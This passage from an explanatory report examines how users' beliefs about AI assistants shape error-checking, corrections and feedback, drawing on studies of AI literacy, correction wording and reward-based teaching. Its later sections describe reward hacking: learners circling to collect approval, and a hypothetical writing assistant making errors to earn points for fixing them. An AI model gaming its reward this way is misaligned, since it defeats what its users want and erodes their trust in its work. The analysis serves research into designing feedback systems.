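The two experiments taught similar things, but only AuPair's users could do much with what they learned. In the cover letter experiment, the program chose two suggestions at random and had the model rewrite each with a mistake, so the errors had nothing to do with how a language model generates text. Nothing in the letter or the instruction indicated which suggestions would be flawed, and users could find them only by reading closely. The structural video may even have led viewers to think such errors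 were unlikely. Language models rarely make grammatical mistakes on their own, and viewers who learned that the program filtered its suggestions might have assumed that it had removed the bad ones.

Corrections also affected the two systems differently. When an AuPair listener told the station to avoid a word, the songs that followed changed, so knowing how to choose the word helped repeatedly. A letter writer who fixed a verb improved only that sentence. Instructions could change the content and tone of later suggestions but could not stop the errors, because the program added them after generating the suggestions. The letter writers therefore needed help spotting errors. AuPair's listeners had less trouble noticing what needed correcting, since they could hear whether they liked a song, but they needed help steering the system.

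Another possible explanation, from Rismani and colleagues, is that people take a detailed account of a system as a sign of its competence. People who hear how a system works may trust it more and check it less. Some research on explanations of individual answers supports this. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that, in an experiment on tutoring decisions, people followed wrong AI suggestions more often when a written argument came with them, while highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a finding that longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. It adds that explanations can help when they show where the system's reasoning differs from the user's.

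The ratings from the cover-letter experiment support this account only in part. The structural group found the assistant easier to use, although the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But when asked whether the suggestions were free of errors, they gave an average rating of only 2.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 in the functional group. They clearly did not believe the assistant wrote flawless English, but they may have trusted themselves too much. One of them said the assistant worked well because they could "either use the suggestions effectively or dismiss them if they are bad".

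A simpler possibility is that the longer video tired people or gave them too much to think about. Five of the 24 people who watched it gave the wrong answer when asked whether CoAuthor relied on AI, a question everyone in the functional group got right. The researchers think these five misread the question, which contained a "not". If so, they were already reading less carefully before they started their letters. Cabrera and colleagues cite work by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which people who could see more of a model's workings were worse at detecting its errors, apparently because they had too much information.

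An experiment could separate these explanations by adding two groups. One would watch a nine-minute video with no information about how the assistant works. If this group also let more errors through, the cause would be the length of the video. The other would watch a four-minute video warning that wrong words and verbs appear in the first few words of a suggestion, where the program had been set to put them. If knowing where errors occur is what matters, this group should write the letters with the fewest errors.

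### Lessons in AI literacy

Schools and employers who teach people about AI usually explain how it works and warn that it can be wrong. Puppart and Aru (2025) tested such a lesson in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly assigned students in their last years of high school to a control group or to read a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Students adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1 percent of the time, and reading the text did not reduce this rate. The University of Warwick's summary of the paper adds that the text may have led students to reject more of the correct recommendations.

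That would make sense if the text made students more suspicious without helping them identify which answers to suspect. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and a lesson leads a student to reject 10 more of them at random. On average, the student will avoid 2 wrong answers and throw away 8 right ones. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, by the German research centre TRR 318, reports a similar problem. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify images with advice from an AI system that became less accurate as the experiment went on. Urging people to be sceptical did not help them deal with the bad advice and tended to worsen their performance. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the video on how language models work had a similar weakness, since it made people warier of self-contradictory answers, which were right as often as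 they were wrong.

A longer course with practice had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. Two days before a test, 76 of them attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. They also practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, judging the answer, and deciding whether to revise the prompt or ask another question. In the test, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the researchers had left important information out of three of the prompts without telling the pupils.

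Pupils who attended the workshop used 52 percent of the incomplete prompts without changing them, compared with 67 percent for the other pupils. When they used one, they asked a follow-up question 59 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the others. Their judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also depended more on whether the prompt had been complete. Their final answers were only slightly better, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

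The workshop may have succeeded because it gave pupils a recognisable warning sign. A prompt that leaves out half of the problem is likely to get a poor answer, and pupils can check the prompt without knowing the science. They had practised using this rough error boundary. However, the workshop seems to have affected their actions more than their ability to spot problems. They were not significantly better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones, and Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop strengthened the link between noticing a problem and acting on it.

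The school assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If the less diligent pupils were more likely to be absent, the workshop group would look better than it should. The test came only two days after the workshop. It also did not measure whether pupils could catch a false statement in an answer to a good prompt, which is Ruth's problem with her donor report.

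*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests that AI literacy material for adults at work could include plain summaries of how a model is likely to perform. It points out that a score of 85 percent on a standard test means little to most users. Ruth couldn't tell from such a score whether the errors are in her totals, dates or list of donors. A useful summary might say that the assistant copies figures reliably but often adds them up wrongly, if tests had shown this.

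Such a summary may be hard to write for a general assistant, because its errors don't follow the pattern people expect. Anthis and colleagues describe a "jagged frontier", where AI fails at some tasks people find easy and succeeds at others they find hard. They argue that users can cope with an unfamiliar pattern if it is clear enough. A calculator is nothing like a person, for instance, but people readily rely on it because they know exactly what it can do. A language model's weak spots are less clear and can change with each update, so a summary would need regular revision.

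An organisation also can't find its best reviewers by asking people how much they know about AI. The French pupils' answers to a questionnaire about their views of AI and their understanding of its limits had almost no correlation (0.01) with their test scores. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes a study in which people using ChatGPT generally overestimated how well they had done, and those who considered themselves more AI-literate tended to overestimate more. A manager who wants to know whether a course has worked would learn more by counting how many planted errors people find in a document before and after it.

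## How people word their corrections

Suppose Ruth wants the assistant to fix the draft, which thanks a company that gave nothing. Because she sees the assistant as a colleague, she may explain what went wrong and why it matters, which would give it more information than a bare command from Omar. But she may also fill her message with courtesies, or leave out facts that a real colleague would know. Researchers have mostly studied how people greet machines, instruct them and complain about their output. They have rarely compared the corrections of people who see assistants differently, so the evidence is indirect.

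### Greeting a robot receptionist

A robot called Tank worked for several years as a receptionist at Carnegie Mellon University. Visitors typed to it on a keyboard, and it answered aloud, with a face shown on a screen. It gave directions and weather reports, and told stories about its dog and its time at the CIA. Lee, Kiesler and Forlizzi (2010), in *Receptionist or Information Kiosk*, analysed the logs of 1,180 encounters from spring 2008. Visitors opened about half of these with a greeting, which the researchers took as a sign that those visitors were treating Tank as a receptionist rather than an information kiosk.

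The researchers excluded 125 encounters in which the visitor greeted Tank and left, and 110 that consisted only of abuse or nonsense. In the remaining encounters, visitors who greeted Tank behaved differently from the others in many ways. Each percentage is the share of encounters that included the behaviour at least once.

| | Greeted Tank | Did not greet Tank |
|---|---|---|
| Average words typed | 12.6 | 8.4 |
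| Average turns taken | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| Made small talk | 22% | 3% |
| Acknowledged a reply | 23% | 15% |
| Built on what Tank had said | 35% | 23% |
| Typed keywords without a verb | 23% | 30% |
| Gave an order | 17% | 10% |
| Asked about a practical matter | 50% | 52% |
| Rephrased their own message | 27% | 23% |

Rephrasing comes closest to a correction, and the small difference between greeters and the others could easily be chance. Greeters also took more turns, so they had more opportunities to rephrase. They were no more likely to ask about practical matters, and much of their extra talk was small talk or questions about Tank. Their individual messages weren't longer either. If the averages describe whole encounters, greeters typed about 2.3 words per turn (12.6 / 5.5) and the others about 2.6 (8.4 / 3.2).

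Lee and colleagues predicted that greeters would write less as if they were entering computer commands. Greeters used fewer bare keywords, but they gave more orders. That makes sense, because people also say "tell me where the bathroom is" to other people. A short command from Omar is therefore weak evidence that he sees the assistant as a tool.

Nobody asked the visitors what they thought Tank was, and those who greeted it may be polite to everyone. Tank matched typed words against fixed patterns, so explaining more fully often didn't help. When a visitor typed "you are so good", Tank didn't recognize the phrase and suggested rephrasing. The visitor tried "you look great", and Tank said thank you. A language model can make much better use of an explanation, so the logs can't show whether social talk helps an assistant today. They do suggest that people who talk more to a machine don't necessarily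 work harder to make themselves understood.

### Choosing words for the listener

According to Lee and colleagues, the linguist Kerstin Fischer had earlier found a similar pattern among people instructing mobile robots. Those who greeted the robot tended to use full sentences and to call it "he" or "she". They also used words such as "next" and "then", which show how the parts of an instruction fit together. This is more encouraging for the agent frame, since a correction with several steps is easier to follow when the order is clear. But it is again a correlation between how people open a conversation and how they continue it.

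Holly Branigan and colleagues tested the effect of beliefs directly in *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (2011). Participants and a partner took turns naming pictures for each other to pick out. The researchers told participants that the partner was a person or a computer, but the partner's responses were always scripted. People tended to repeat the partner's word for an object. They did so more when they thought the partner was a computer, especially one presented as less capable.

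People probably do this because they want to use words the partner is sure to understand, and the partner's own words are a safe choice. This could give Omar a small advantage. If the assistant has headed a section "Community impact", he may use that name in his correction, while Ruth writes "the bit about the families" and trusts her colleague to know what she means. However, the experiments were about names for objects, and someone correcting a draft can use the right name and still not explain what is wrong.

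People's beliefs about a listener can also change how much they tell it. In a preregistered experiment, Reis and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 people to write simulated symptom reports for either an AI chatbot or a human doctor. The University of Würzburg, where Reis works, says the reports described unusual headaches and flu-like symptoms. Reports for the chatbot were less suitable for judging how urgently the patient needed care. They were also shorter, at about 228 characters compared with 255, according to Medical Dialogues' *Incomplete Symptom Reporting to AI May Affect Health Assessments, Study Suggests*.

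This is stronger evidence than the robot logs because the experiment randomly assigned participants to write to either a chatbot or an actual doctor. If Ruth writes to her assistant somewhat as she would to a person, she may include more useful detail than Omar. But participants may have thought that a doctor would make better use of the details. Even the difference between a chatbot and a doctor changed the length of what they wrote by only about 11 percent. Calling the same chatbot a colleague instead of a tool would probably have a smaller effect.

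### Habits from teaching people

Seeing an assistant as an agent can also mislead users about what a correction should contain. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) watched people without AI expertise try to improve a chatbot by rewriting its instructions. The task was close to correcting an assistant because participants had to respond to bad answers. They tried ideas as they came up instead of testing them systematically. They also carried over expectations from instructing other people and generalised too quickly, which kept them from writing effective instructions.

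Participants preferred to state what they wanted and were reluctant to give examples. A general description often works with people, who can fill in the details from experience. But if Ruth asks for a "warmer" thank-you letter, the assistant has to guess which of many kinds of warmth she means. Pasting in a letter that her donors liked would give it far more information.

People also expect to give an instruction only once, because a colleague will normally remember it and repeating it may seem rude. An assistant can follow an instruction in its next answer but stop following it later in a long conversation. A user who assumes the assistant remembers won't repeat the instruction and may not check whether the assistant still follows it.

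Participants also drew conclusions from single attempts. When an instruction worked once, they often considered the problem solved, and when it failed once, they might decide the chatbot couldn't do the task. One success is fairly good evidence of what a competent person can do, but it is weaker evidence for a language model, which may fail when the next user words the same question differently.

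Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues worked with GPT-3, and current models follow instructions much better, so these habits probably do less harm now. They are still a reason to doubt that an agent frame makes corrections better overall. It may help users to explain themselves as they would to a colleague, but not to rely on the assistant having a colleague's memory and experience.

Learning technical language may not help much either. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) found that 120 beginning programmers struggled both to write prompts and to edit them. They might not have known the right terms, or how much they needed to tell the model. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of terms by changing the technical vocabulary in students' prompts, and also traced how students edited prompts that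 had failed. The information in a prompt predicted whether it succeeded, while poor vocabulary was only correlated with failure. Many students got stuck making trivial edits.

This suggests that Ruth doesn't need to learn how AI experts talk. If the assistant has thanked the wrong company, saying which company is wrong will help more than rewording "check the thank-yous" three times. This could also be why, in the cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues, knowing how the assistant worked led only a few people to write more detailed instructions.

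### Why users say so little

Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people. Eleven regularly used chatbots for complex work such as coding and research. The other five, who included school teachers and retired people, mostly used them for simpler things such as general questions and clothing recommendations. The interviewees gave several reasons for sending poor corrections. Ten said that assistants lost track of the context. When an answer went wrong, people often first repeated or rephrased the request, which one person put down to "sheer laziness".

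Sharma and colleagues analysed the interviews using the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in a cooperative conversation try to be relevant, truthful, clear and suitably informative. They identified four barriers to good feedback and, for each, described a failure by the assistant and one by the user.

| Barrier | What the assistant does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
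| Common ground | Drifts away from the goal | Restarts the conversation or gives up |
| Verifiability | Makes claims without evidence | Accepts them without checking |
| Communication | Doesn't ask what an unclear request means | Can't put the problem into words |
| Informativeness | Leaves things out or does more than the user asked | Sends too little, such as "try again" |

The communication barrier is the most relevant to the agent frame. Users sent comments such as "Fix the vocabulary", and some knew that their comments were unclear. One said, "I know what I want semantically, but I can't phrase it". Between people, a vague comment is often good enough because the listener can help to complete it by asking a question or objecting. The listener's face can help too. One interviewee said that when you give a person feedback, "you can sometimes see it in their eyes" if they are confused.

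Assistants give users much less of this help. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents logs of almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns. If Ruth sends an assistant a brief comment because she expects it to ask about anything unclear, as a colleague would, she will probably get a new draft based on a guess.

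Many users eventually stop correcting the assistant and fix the output themselves. "It's faster to do it myself than to keep prompting", one interviewee said. This can be a sensible choice. If a correction takes t minutes to write and check, and works with probability p each time, a user who keeps trying will need on average

expected time = t / p

Suppose Omar could reorganise the report by hand in 20 minutes, and each correction takes 3 minutes to write. If he thinks half of his corrections will work, he can expect to finish in 6 minutes by correcting the assistant. If after two failures he thinks only one in ten will work, the expected time rises to 30 minutes, and doing the job himself would be faster. This fits the interviewee who would stop giving feedback once the assistant "gets basic things wrong more than twice". Writing a correction may never make sense for a wrong month, which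 Omar can retype in seconds.

But p also depends on what Omar writes. If the first two messages failed because they were vague, he may give up on an assistant that could have followed a clear message. People who expect corrections to fail put less effort into them, which makes failure more likely.

Other interviewees restarted the conversation. Sharma and colleagues cite experiments by Philippe Laban and others in which models that received information bit by bit tended to commit to early guesses and had trouble revising them. Restarting can remove such a guess, but it also discards everything the user has explained. It works best if the user states the goal and the lessons from the failed attempt in the first message.

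Some of the less experienced users did not correct the assistant at all. One said, "I didn't know it was possible." Their functional model lacked a basic fact, that they could respond to a bad draft by asking for a better one. The agent frame might help, because someone who thinks of the assistant as a colleague should find it natural to reply.

These explanations come from a few people's memories of their own behaviour, and the interviews did not compare users with different frames. Sharma and colleagues then built an interface, FeedbackGPT, to lower the four barriers.

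### How often users correct an assistant

Sharma and colleagues argue that people rarely give chatbots feedback. They cite *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), in which 38,992 of about 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, or 3.89 percent, contained feedback. That percentage makes users seem more passive than they are, because many conversations consist of one question and one answer, which leaves no opportunity for written feedback.

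Shi and colleagues looked at the 148,715 conversations with more than one turn and found feedback, including thanks and praise, in about 12.8 percent. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations, or about 9 percent.

Even these figures may be far too low. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) hand-labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Thirty-four of the conversations came from WildChat, the collection Shi and colleagues used. In 30 of those 34, the user's second message contained feedback, though praise was rare.

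A broad definition explains part of the difference. Liu and colleagues count a rephrased request as feedback, as well as a request for something missing, such as labels on a chart. Shi and colleagues also relied on GPT-4 to find feedback, and automatic methods can miss a lot. When Liu and colleagues tested a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, on their hand-labelled conversations, its precision was 61 percent and its recall 36 percent. The true number of messages with feedback is then

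true number = number flagged × precision / recall

If the model flags 1,000 messages, about 610 of them contain feedback. Those 610 are only 36 percent of all the messages with feedback, so the true total is about 1,700. This ratio can't be applied to the figures from Shi and colleagues, who used a different model and different criteria, but it shows that a count of this kind can be wrong by a large factor.

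Habits may also be changing, as *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports that newer collections of conversations tend to contain more feedback. Users of AI agents correct them often. *PersonaForge* (2026) found that users explicitly pointed out errors in 38.7 percent of sessions with more than one turn. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, programmers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 percent of prompts. They also interrupted it in 4.5 percent of turns.

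The most common type of user in these logs was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and meticulously corrects the agent's work. These users seem willing to give feedback, but they are open-source programmers who chose to publish their sessions, and they have advantages that Ruth lacks. They know the technical terms, and they can often tell that something is wrong because the program fails. Baumann and colleagues also used language models to classify the messages and sessions, which introduces some error.

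Users can correct an agent often and still miss the most important errors. Programmers pushed back about equally often whether they wrote all the code themselves, shared the work or let the agent write practically everything. Yet when the agent wrote practically everything, the code introduced 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves. The sessions may have differed in other ways, such as the kind of project, but the users' corrections evidently did not remove the difference.

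*PersonaForge* counted about 7,000 user corrections of lost context and only 316 of invented content. Users can easily tell that an agent has forgotten an instruction because they remember giving it, but they usually have to look up a fact to notice that it was invented. Invented content may also have been less common in these sessions, but the count can't show this because it covers only the errors that users mentioned.

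The number of corrections also depends on the system. *SWE-Together* (2026) tested coding agents with simulated users based on real sessions and found that more capable agents needed fewer corrections. If Ruth corrects her assistant less than she did a year ago, she may have become careless, or the assistant may have improved. Somebody would have to count the errors left in her reports to find out which.

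### One fault, three corrections

Suppose the assistant has shortened the opening of the donor report, as Ruth asked, but the report still thanks Hartwell Foods, a company that gave nothing. The table shows three possible corrections and their scores on the four dimensions of feedback quality, with 1 point for each dimension a correction satisfies.

| Style | Correction | Goal-referenced | Actionable | Articulated | Progressive |
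|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | "Hi again! You kept the opening short this time, thank you. Something feels a bit off in the thank-yous, though. Could you take another look? Sorry to be a pain!" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Command | "Delete the thanks to Hartwell Foods." | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Specific | "Donors must be able to trust the thank-you list. Hartwell Foods gave nothing, so remove it and check the other names against the attached records. Keep the new short opening." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

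The social and specific messages are both 30 words long, but the social one scores 1 out of 4 and the specific one 4. The social message gets its point for mentioning that the opening improved, which makes the assistant more likely to leave the opening alone. It doesn't identify the wrong name or explain how Ruth knows it's wrong. The six-word command scores 2, so it is more useful than the social message despite being shorter.

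The command is enough if Hartwell Foods is the only mistake, but the specific message is better when there may be others. The words "gave nothing" show that the error is factual, not one of tone, and the records let the assistant look for similar errors. Sharma and colleagues report that their interviewees almost always corrected only the output in front of them and rarely told the assistant how to do the work.

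The social message scores badly because it leaves out information, not because it is polite. Adding "please" and "thank you" to the specific message would leave its score at 4. People are more likely to describe themselves as polite towards more advanced AI, according to *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026), but it is unclear whether politeness changes the quality of the answers. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against treating the effect of any one tone as a robust property of language models.

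The effect of specific information is much better established. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a language model plant errors in answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. For example, it swapped a cause with its effect or deleted an essential detail. The same model and a smaller one then revised the answers with either no feedback or one of three kinds. The table shows how often they fixed the planted error.

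| Feedback | Larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) | Smaller model (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86% | 49% |
| The answer is wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What is wrong | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

More specific feedback helped both models, especially the smaller one. Explaining how to fix an error, instead of only saying that the answer was wrong, repaired 21 more errors in every 100 for the smaller model and 6 more for the larger one. Vague corrections are therefore often good enough with a strong assistant, which may help explain why people keep sending them.

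Feedback from real conversations also raised the share of problems solved, from 70 to 89 percent for the larger model and from 26 to 53 percent for the smaller one. These percentages are rough, because the automatic check behind them agreed only weakly with human judges (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The experiment with planted errors probably understates how much Ruth's information matters. A strong model can often find a reversed condition in a program without help, because the answer contradicts itself or general knowledge. It can't determine that Hartwell Foods gave nothing unless its material includes that fact. But the model that wrote the feedback had also planted the errors, so its feedback could identify them exactly. Ruth may be mistaken, and a specific but false correction could introduce an error into a correct report.

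The best way to give information may also depend on the assistant. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replayed 58 recorded coding tasks with five models and a simulated version of each original user. Which model performed best depended on how the users made their requests, such as whether they gave the details at the start or only when a particular situation came up.

A longer correction is better if it gives the assistant information it lacks, such as the report's purpose, a fact about a donor, or why a sentence is wrong. An agent frame probably makes people write more, but there is little evidence that it makes their corrections more specific. Visitors who greeted Tank mainly added small talk, while people who wrote to a doctor added useful medical detail. Ruth's corrections are likely to be better than Omar's if she explains things to the assistant as she would to a new employee,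 and worse if she assumes it already knows the food bank as well as she does.

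## What people think feedback does, and what a system learns from it

Ruth's note about Hartwell Foods could also improve next year's report. If the assistant learned from it, the next draft would thank only companies that gave something. Ruth may expect the assistant to learn from the note, as a new employee normally would, and so explain the rule behind it. Omar, who doesn't expect a tool to learn, may just delete the name. Both are guessing how the system will use a correction, and a developer who wants the system to learn from corrections has to guess what users mean by them. If either guess is wrong, the system can learn the wrong thing even from a clear correction.

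### Teaching with two buttons

Most experiments on this question used reinforcement learning programs far simpler than a chatbot. Such a program tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn more reward. Usually a programmer writes a rule that gives out the reward, but a person can also give it by pressing a button. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had untrained people teach a simulated robot a new task this way, to test whether people give the kind of reward the method assumes.

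People don't always use rewards to judge what an agent has just done. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, describe an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which people gave more reward than punishment and seemed to use rewards to guide what the agent did next. If someone presses the reward button to encourage a robot to pick up a spoon, but the robot has just dropped an egg, the program may learn to drop eggs.

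Knox and colleagues tested whether people give different feedback when they believe they are teaching. Students watched a program play Tetris and pressed one key for good moves and another for bad ones. The program always learned from the key presses, but only 27 of the students knew this. The other 30 thought they were critiquing a recording. The researchers thought teachers might stop giving feedback once the program played well enough, or might pay closer attention than critics would.

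The results supported neither hunch. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their programs cleared similar numbers of lines. Under a standard assumption about how large a difference might be, the data were 4.7 times as likely if the role had no effect on the amount of feedback as if it had one. For the program's performance, the ratio was 4.3. This is moderate evidence that the role made little difference, rather than just a failure to find one. But the program may also have been good at learning from either kind of feedback.

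A second experiment suggests that more feedback isn't necessarily better. Some programs were designed to play worse when feedback became less frequent, to get the trainer's attention. Among 36 successful trainers, this may have drawn more feedback, but it didn't produce better players. Across all trainers, the programs that always chose the move they rated best learned to play better than those that sometimes chose a lower-rated one.

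Two keys also leave little room for teaching. People with more ways to express themselves behave differently when they think someone will learn from them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) analysed data from an experiment in which 60 people moved across a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some people were told only to earn points for themselves. Others were told that another person would learn by watching them, and that they would get a bonus if that person did well. This second group was more likely to visit several of the safe colours and to loop over safe tiles, which lost them no points and showed the learner where it was safe to walk. They thought they were teaching a person, though, so the effect might be weaker with a machine.

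*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies which found that people often adjust their judgements when they believe an AI system will learn from them. Some override their own preferences to teach the system the norms they think it should have. For example, someone might enjoy a gushing thank-you letter but rate it poorly because they don't want the assistant to gush at everyone.

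### Rewards as messages

A learning program may also treat a reward differently from how the person giving it intended. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of parents who hand a small child a sticker for using the toilet. The parents may intend the sticker as an incentive, expecting the child to use the toilet again to get more stickers. Or they may intend it as a message, expecting the child to reason that its parents don't give out stickers for nothing, so using the toilet must be right.

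Feedback meant as an incentive is hard to distinguish from feedback meant as a message until a task has several steps. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), 39 people trained virtual dogs to follow a path into a house without stepping in the garden. After each step, the trainer chose a response on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. Trainers who meant these as incentives should have made sure that a dog couldn't earn more by walking in circles than by going home. But 36 of the 39 gave feedback that a dog could exploit in this way. On one six-step loop, along the path and back through the garden, a dog would have collected an average of +1.20.

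The trainers knew that dogs like praise. Thirty-five of them said a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing. The results were also similar when the scale offered only physical responses, such as shocks and biscuits, or only spoken ones. When people trained one dog over several days, they reduced the rewards as it improved but kept giving them even after it had done the task perfectly for a week.

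In three further experiments, each with 180 people, the learners actually responded to the feedback. Some ran on programs that treated it as a quantity to maximise, and others on programs that treated it as evidence of what the trainer wanted. People could teach both kinds to stay on the path, but only the second kind reliably learned to enter the house. The reward-maximising learners tended to walk back and forth collecting praise. In the two experiments with dogs, trainers did not reduce their rewards in response. The pattern was similar when Ho and colleagues replaced the dogs with children.

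The reward-maximising programs could be taught. A simulated trainer succeeded with every program by rewarding only arrival at the house and punishing steps backwards or into the garden. Human trainers could have done the same, but they seem to have had a strong habit of using rewards to say "yes, that's right".

Ho and colleagues chose dogs partly because people are unlikely to credit them with sophisticated minds, yet the trainers still expected the dogs to infer what their feedback meant. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports something similar for punishment between people, who expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one. Omar may therefore mean a thumbs-down as a message even though he calls the assistant a tool. This is an extrapolation, because these findings are about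 dogs and people, not tools.

### Will it remember?

With a chatbot, the user also has to guess how long a correction will last. The correction becomes part of the text the system works from, so it can affect the rest of the conversation. It affects later conversations only if the product saves it, for example through a memory feature. It may affect other people's conversations if the developer trains a later model on users' conversations, but it is one message among millions, and the user will never know whether it made a difference.

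A product's design can mislead people about what their feedback does. A11y Paradise's glossary entry *AI Mental Model* says that some chatbots have unlabeled feedback buttons, which leads blind users to believe that corrections typed into the chat will improve future answers. This is a sensible conclusion for someone who can't tell what the buttons are for. A glossary entry can't show how common the belief is, and sighted users who never press the buttons may share it.

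A wrong belief about memory can waste effort. Suppose Ruth also sends a letter to donors every month. Explaining her rule about thank-yous takes her five minutes longer than deleting one name, but would save her two minutes on each of the next 12 letters if the assistant kept to it. The expected saving is

chance that the lesson lasts × 12 × 2 minutes

The explanation is worth writing if the chance that the assistant will save the rule is above 5/24, or about 21 percent. Omar assumes the chance is zero, so he will never explain anything, even to an assistant that could save the rule. Ruth may explain the rule to an assistant that forgets it overnight. The five minutes she loses matter less than the risk that she skips the list of thank-yous next month because she thinks she has dealt with the problem.

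Most managers say they would try to teach a drafter even when it is described as a tool. After the document reviews described earlier, Wiles and colleagues asked managers whether they would give feedback or coaching to improve the drafter. In organisations without AI agents on their charts, 85 percent of managers said yes when the drafter was labelled a tool. Labelling it a human employee raised that share by 8 points. Labelling it an AI employee raised it by 2 points, which could easily be chance, and this effect did not differ measurably in organisations that listed AI agents.

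Managers were keener to coach a person than a tool, but calling the AI an employee had no detectable effect. With a standard error of about 3 points, the effect could be anywhere from −5 to +8 points, so the AI employee label could still matter as much as the human one. There was also little room for improvement above 85 percent. And saying yes to coaching takes no effort, so some managers who say they would coach a drafter may not do it.

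### How approval can reward going in circles

The dogs that walked back and forth were maximising their rewards correctly. Suppose a teacher gives +2 for each step towards a door and −1 for each step away from it. A step forward and a step back earn

2 − 1 = +1

and leave the learner where it was. If the door is four steps away, walking straight there earns 8 points and ends the session. A learner that first goes back and forth k times earns 8 + k. With unlimited time it does best by never finishing, although the teacher has approved of every right step and disapproved of every wrong one.

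Whether a learner falls into this trap depends on how far ahead it looks. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so that a point earned one step later counts as only γ points now, where γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. A learner one step from the door can enter and earn 2. It can also step back, step forward and then enter, which is worth

−1 + 2γ + 2γ²

If γ is 0.9, the detour is worth 2.42, so the learner takes it. It then faces the same choice and takes another detour. If γ is 0.5, the detour is worth 0.5 and the learner enters. The learner's choice changes at a γ of about 0.82.

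The teacher can remove the loop by making the penalty for a step back larger than the reward for a step forward. If a step back scores −3, each round trip loses a point. But the experiments with dogs suggest that people don't readily do this, even after watching the learner go in circles. A developer can instead change the learner. The Tetris program that Knox and colleagues used treats each key press as the person's full judgment of a recent move, and chooses the move it expects to be judged best instead of adding up points over time. On the path to the door, it would always step forward, because +2 is better than −1.

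A writing assistant could, in principle, have the same problem. Suppose Ruth gives 2 points for every error the assistant fixes and subtracts 1 for every error she finds. A system trained to maximise its total points would do best by making errors and then fixing them. This incentive does not arise when Ruth types a correction and the assistant simply acts on it, because the assistant is then interpreting text and receives no points.

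The danger arises when developers turn approval into a score and train a system on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people typically compare a system's outputs, and the developer trains the system to produce the kind they prefer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most RLHF for language models concerns single responses, which leaves little opportunity for loops. Training on approval collected over a long conversation would leave more.

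### Working out what the teacher wants

A learner that treats feedback as a message has to work out which goal would have led the teacher to send it. Bayes' rule gives the general form:

P(goal | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | goal, assumed model of the teacher) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how plausible a goal was before the feedback, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner calculates the right-hand side for every possible goal and scales the results so that they add up to 1. The calculation requires an assumption about how this teacher gives feedback, and a wrong assumption can lead to a wrong conclusion even when the feedback is honest.

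The same rule applies to smaller questions, such as what it means when Ruth says nothing. Suppose 20 percent of the paragraphs in her drafts contain an error, and she has read one of them without commenting. Assume also that she never objects to a correct paragraph. If the system assumes that she catches 90 percent of errors, it will put the chance that this paragraph is wrong at

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.02

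But if she actually catches 40 percent, about the share that managers caught in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, the chance is

0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.13

The true chance of an error is more than five times what the system assumes. If the system trains on her silence as approval, it will learn to repeat mistakes she missed.

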